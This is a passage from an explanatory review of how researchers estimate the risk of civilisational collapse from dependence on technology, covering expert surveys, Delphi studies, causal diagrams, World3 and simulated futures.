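| Survey weighted by past accuracy | Low to medium | Low | Poor, because nobody has a track record |
| Structured discussion among experts | Medium to high | Medium | Good |
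| Prediction market | Medium | Low | Needs an event with a clear date |

Extrapolation works best for events that keep happening at different sizes, such as asteroid impacts. When there is no record of similar events, researchers can multiply the probabilities of the steps that lead to a disaster, but the result depends heavily on the probabilities they choose. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby used a simple model of this kind to estimate the chance that research on altered influenza viruses would cause a pandemic. The virologist Ron Fouchier used the same model and got a figure more than ten million times lower.

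A fault tree starts from one failure and works backwards to its causes. For example, a hospital loses power if both the mains supply and the generator fail. This method suits a single building or reactor, but it handles shared causes badly. A Bayesian network can include a flood that disables both the mains and the generator, because it records how likely each event is given the others. However, a standard Bayesian network cannot contain loops. To represent a spiral like the one in the overwhelmed government office, researchers would have to repeat the network for every month and supply many more probabilities, most of which would be guesses.

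In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read a summary of one another's reasons, and answer again. This suits the study of a slow process because people from different fields can explain how they think the parts connect. But whoever runs the discussion can also influence their answers. When Manheim asked infectious-disease experts about a natural disease that kills a billion people, they disputed that it could happen. He challenged them to give a fundamental reason why not, then asked what such a disease would have to be like. By the end, only one still called it impossible. The others may have changed their minds because they considered the question more carefully, or because Manheim persuaded them.

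Skilled forecasters would not solve the problem either, because a society could take decades to become dangerously dependent on technology. The best forecasters in a large tournament on world events became much less accurate when they predicted more than 12 months ahead. Baum (2020), in *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*, points out that any estimate also depends on how severe an event must be to count. Existing surveys differ widely on this.

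### What experts have been asked

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six. His estimates include one in 30 for unforeseen human-caused risks and one in 50 for other human-caused risks that he doesn't list separately. He gives no estimate for collapse from the ordinary use of technology, which would have to fall under those two entries or under another heading such as AI. The two entries make up nearly a third of his total, but nobody can tell how much of that, if any, belongs to this scenario. Ord warns readers not to treat his numbers as completely objective.

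In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 89 skilled forecasters and 80 experts estimated the chance that humanity would be extinct by 2100. The median estimate was 1 percent among the forecasters and 6 percent among the experts. The organisers asked separately about AI, nuclear weapons and disease, but not about dependence on useful technology. They also asked about lesser catastrophes, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, which excludes a slower decline that kills as many people.

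Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. One randomly chosen group gave a median 5 percent chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Another group gave a median of 10 percent when asked about the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control AI. An outcome cannot be more likely from one cause than from all causes together, so either the wording affected the answers or the groups differed by chance. Both questions also combined extinction with disempowerment, so a researcher who expected people to grow rich but lose their influence could have given the same answer as one who expected everybody to die.

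*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 Delphi study of 272 experts, comes closest to the scenario, because its 24 risks include overreliance on AI and loss of human agency. Loss of human agency, as the study defines it, covers people who hand over key decisions and may become "cognitively enfeebled". Between September and November 2025, the experts answered up to three rounds of questions. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Overreliance ranked 20th by severity, but eighth when all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most.

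The experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5 percent chance of a catastrophic result, even if governments and companies took practical precautions. This only weakly supports the scenario, because "catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion, or comparable harm to something like democracy. A loss of $100 billion is roughly a thousandth of a year's world output, and Spain lost about the same share of its own output in the 2025 blackout. One participant noted that a million software engineers on $100,000 a year would lose that much in a year without work, even if society as a whole were flourishing.

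Five years is also a short time for a process that might take decades. The researchers acknowledge that experts may have found it easier to picture severe harm from an attack than from gradual social change. The written comments also show that the experts had different harms in mind, so an average of their answers does not measure any one of them. When rating the loss of human agency, one expert cited suicides linked to the use of chatbots for emotional support, while another gave a 10 percent chance of catastrophe partly because of gradual disempowerment.

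The panel was not a neutral sample, since some experts nominated themselves and 79 percent came from Europe or North America. Manheim is among the paper's authors, many of whom also served on the panel, so some judgements may come from the people who developed the arguments.

Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artficial Intelligence*, used interviews to study how AI might harm the environment indirectly once industries come to rely on it. They spoke to six people for 30 to 60 minutes each, two about farming and biodiversity, two about oil and gas, and two about waste. They asked about regulation, the interviewee's own field and how people there saw AI, but not about the probability of societal collapse. From the interviews and a literature review, they describe industries that become locked into AI systems and local knowledge that disappears, both of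 which resemble dependence. But they structured the interviews around their own framework and sorted the answers into categories drawn from it, so the interviews could hardly test the framework. They say the interviews are illustrations, not empirical evidence.

### What a list of hazards leaves out

Ord's list and the tournament's questions divide risk by hazard. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) argues that this misses much of the danger, because a hazard does most of its damage through the society it strikes. Besides vulnerability, the paper considers amplification and latent risk. Amplification makes the damage much larger than the direct impact, as when one ship blocked the Suez Canal in 2021 and held up trade worth billions of dollars. Latent risk stays dormant until conditions change. For example, if governments were cooling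 the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere and had to stop, temperatures would jump.

A list of hazards can hide the risk that comes from dependence on technology. Suppose a severe solar storm, a pandemic and a major war each have a 10 percent chance of happening this century, and each would have a 2 percent chance of causing collapse if it happened. The total risk is about 0.6 percent. If dependence doubles the chance that each event causes collapse, the total rises to about 1.2 percent. A list would show three hazards at 0.4 percent each and no entry for dependence, although it accounts for half the total. Eliminating one hazard would reduce the total to 0.8 percent, while undoing the dependence would reduce it to 0.6 percent. Adding dependence to the list as a fourth item would count its effect twice, because the figures for the other three already include it.

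Arnscheidt and colleagues think global vulnerability is growing because societies are more connected, less varied and more reliant on technologies that no one person understands. They illustrate the first trend with a hundred ladders leaning against a wall. If someone ties them together, each ladder is less likely to fall, but if one does fall, they all will. They accept that the same trends protect societies against many small shocks.

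They also give a reason a collapse might be permanent, which Kasirzadeh's account lacks. Growing access to energy may have driven much of the industrial revolution, and people have since used up most of the fossil fuels that are easy to reach. Survivors might therefore be unable to industrialise again. But they could take metal from ruined cities far more easily than earlier people could mine it. Arnscheidt and colleagues call any reasoning about such a world speculative.

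Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, classifies causes instead of weaknesses. He divides the structural risks of AI into three groups:

- **Antecedent structural causes** are conditions that already exist in society, such as competition that pushes hospitals to cut staff.
- **Antecedent AI system causes** start with the technology, such as a diagnostic tool that changes who makes decisions.
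- **Deleterious feedback loops** connect the two, as when hospitals that have cut staff need more AI, and the AI then lets them cut more.

The hospital examples are illustrations. Kilian wants researchers to study such processes by mapping scenarios, running simulations and exploring possible futures. In *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, Sundaram and Mani (2025) report that research on existential risk in general has also moved towards studying whole systems, and away from simple causal chains such as nuclear war producing smoke that leads to famine.

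These frameworks make it harder to overlook dependence, but they do not show how dangerous it is. Arnscheidt and colleagues say theirs is not a complete causal model, and they describe the problem as one of deep uncertainty, in which people can't agree on the possible outcomes or how likely each is. Their argument shows that a list of hazards is incomplete, but not whether it omits much.

### A causal diagram

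Researchers can make the argument easier to check by drawing it as a chain of events:

a useful tool spreads → old skills and equipment disappear → one shock stops many services → repairs take longer than supplies last → institutions fail for good

| Link | Evidence that could test it | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Tool spreads → skills and equipment disappear | Controlled experiments, school and hospital records | What people can do without the tool, and how fast they relearn |
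| Skills and equipment disappear → one shock stops many services | Outage reports, registers of suppliers, network models | How many services share a weakness with their own backup |
| Shock → repairs take longer than supplies last | Outage reports, drills | Repair times compared with stocks of food, fuel and medicine |
| Supplies run out → institutions fail for good | Past collapses, simulations | Whether survivors rebuild, and what stops them if they don't |

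Distraction and coordination failure make the links stronger, so they do not have their own boxes. Distracted officials would take longer to notice a fault and organise repairs, and firms that could not agree to share the cost of backups would give up old equipment. The last link needs the most care because Sienicki and Sienicki want separate evidence there that people could not recover.

Experts could give a probability for each link, which would show where they disagree. But errors multiply along the chain, so if they overestimate each of the four links by a factor of three, their final estimate will be 81 times too high. Their judgement is also least reliable at the end of the chain, where they have little modern experience to learn from.

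### World3 and the limits to growth

The best-known simulation of collapse is World3, which Donella Meadows and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described in *The Limits to Growth* (1972). It tracks population, industry, food, pollution and non-renewable resources for the world as a whole. As resources become scarce, industry spends more of its output on extracting them and has less left to replace worn-out factories. In the standard run, growth continues into the twenty-first century, and then industrial output and population fall. When the team doubled the starting stock of resources, growth lasted longer, but pollution then caused the collapse.

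In 2023 Arjuna Nebel and colleagues adjusted the model's settings to fit data from recent decades. The new version still showed growth followed by collapse, but most of its curves peaked higher and a few years later. This result gives only limited support to the model's forecast of collapse, because the data come almost entirely from a period of growth, when a world about to level off can look much like one about to collapse. Nebel and colleagues caution that the model's relationships hold only while its curves are rising, because people would probably reorganise the economy in a collapse.

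World3 simulates a disaster with no attacker and no malfunction, but it has no suppliers, computer networks or forgotten skills, so it cannot test the chain from dependence to collapse. Its collapse comes from the limited resources, pollution and slow reactions that Meadows and colleagues assumed. When they assumed cleaner technology and early limits on births and investment, the simulated world remained stable.

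### Two thousand simulated futures

In *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026) simulated ten possible futures for civilisation over 1,000 years, running each 200 times. Every civilisation starts with a stock of resources and uses a fixed amount each year. It collapses when the stock runs out or a random disaster strikes. It then lies dormant for a set number of years before part of the stock returns and the process starts again.

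A civilisation was active for between 38 and 100 percent of the 1,000 years. Most of the main results follow from the chosen inputs with little more than simple arithmetic, so the range is not a forecast of how different societies would perform.

| Future | Inputs chosen | Result calculated by hand | Average of the simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Age | No loss of resources, no disasters | Never collapses | Never collapsed |
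| Deus Ex Machina | Stock of 900, falling by 1.3 a year | First collapse after 692 years | About 689 years |
| Living with the Land | Stock of 600, falling by 2.5 a year; 100 dormant years; a tenth of the stock returns | Active 38% of the time | 38% |
| Transhumanism | 0.05% chance of disaster a year | 61% of runs avoid collapse | About two-thirds |
| Sword of Damocles | 0.5% chance of disaster a year | First collapse after about 200 years | Under 210 years |

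In *Living with the Land*, for instance, the first stock lasts 240 years. After that, each century of dormancy is followed by a recovery that provides enough for 24 years. Six recoveries fit into the 1,000 years, so the society is active for 384 of them. Blanco and colleagues describe this society as low-impact, yet they gave it the highest rate of resource use of the ten. At a rate of 0.5 instead of 2.5, its first stock would have lasted the whole 1,000 years.

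They say that they did not base the settings for collapse and recovery on observation. The 200 runs don't make up for this, because most inputs varied by only about 5 percent around the chosen values. The runs therefore show what happens if those values are nearly right.

The model also cannot be used to test whether dependence on technology is dangerous. Technology grows while a civilisation is active and shrinks when the civilisation collapses, but the level of technology never affects resource use, the chance of disaster or the speed of recovery. Changing how much technology survives a collapse therefore makes almost no difference to the results. A collapse cannot be permanent in the model either, because every dormant period ends on schedule.

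Blanco and colleagues also tested which inputs mattered most. In most of the futures that collapsed, these were the rate of resource use and the share of resources that returned afterwards. They conclude that using fewer resources may matter at least as much as preventing disasters. But that ranking depends partly on the ranges they tried. They varied resource use 25-fold, from a rate that would exhaust the smallest stock in 4,000 years to one that would exhaust it in 160. More usefully, they found that small changes near certain thresholds had large effects. This suggests that such a model is better used to measure how much a society could recover after a failure than to predict when it will collapse.

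### Are rough numbers worth having?

*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) criticises how the whole field studies these questions. It objects to simple models that treat each threat separately, and to decisions that rest on multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous future benefits. It also argues that the field's definitions hide moral assumptions. One of Bostrom's definitions of existential catastrophe includes a permanent failure to reach a very advanced level of technology, so a society that lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major technological progress would count as a catastrophe. This definition matters here because keeping simpler technologies in use is one way to avoid dependence.

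Their other main complaint is that the field reflects the values of a small group of people. Sundaram and Mani found that authors in the United States and Britain produced 64.8 percent of recent publications, and authors in Africa produced 1.1 percent. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to state their assumptions, learn from fields such as disaster planning and climate science, and give the public more say. Public discussion could help decide which losses are acceptable, though it cannot establish how long a power grid would take to repair.

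Beard and colleagues respond to doubts about numerical estimates by pointing out that people have to set priorities anyway. Some choices also trade one danger for another, as when a hospital must either install a security patch at once or test it first. A planner who refuses to estimate either risk still has to choose, and nobody else can check the reasoning. Leaving dependence on technology off a list of risks because its probability is unknown has much the same effect as giving it a probability of zero.

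This defence of rough numbers works only when the uncertainty is smaller than the differences between the options. In the Delphi study, the average severity of the top five AI risks ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49 on a five-point scale, so their order means little. For collapse through dependence, a single percentage would be even less informative. Beard and colleagues recommend following the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which states how likely something is separately from how confident it is in the evidence. An expert could then say that collapse is unlikely but that they have very low confidence in the evidence, which is a reason to collect more evidence rather than dismiss the danger.

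They also suggest forecasting near misses instead of collapse itself. For example, forecasters could estimate the chance that, before 2030, a payment failure will last more than a week in a country of at least ten million people. Unlike an estimate of collapse this century, that forecast could be checked by 2030, but people who did well on it might still do badly on longer-range questions.
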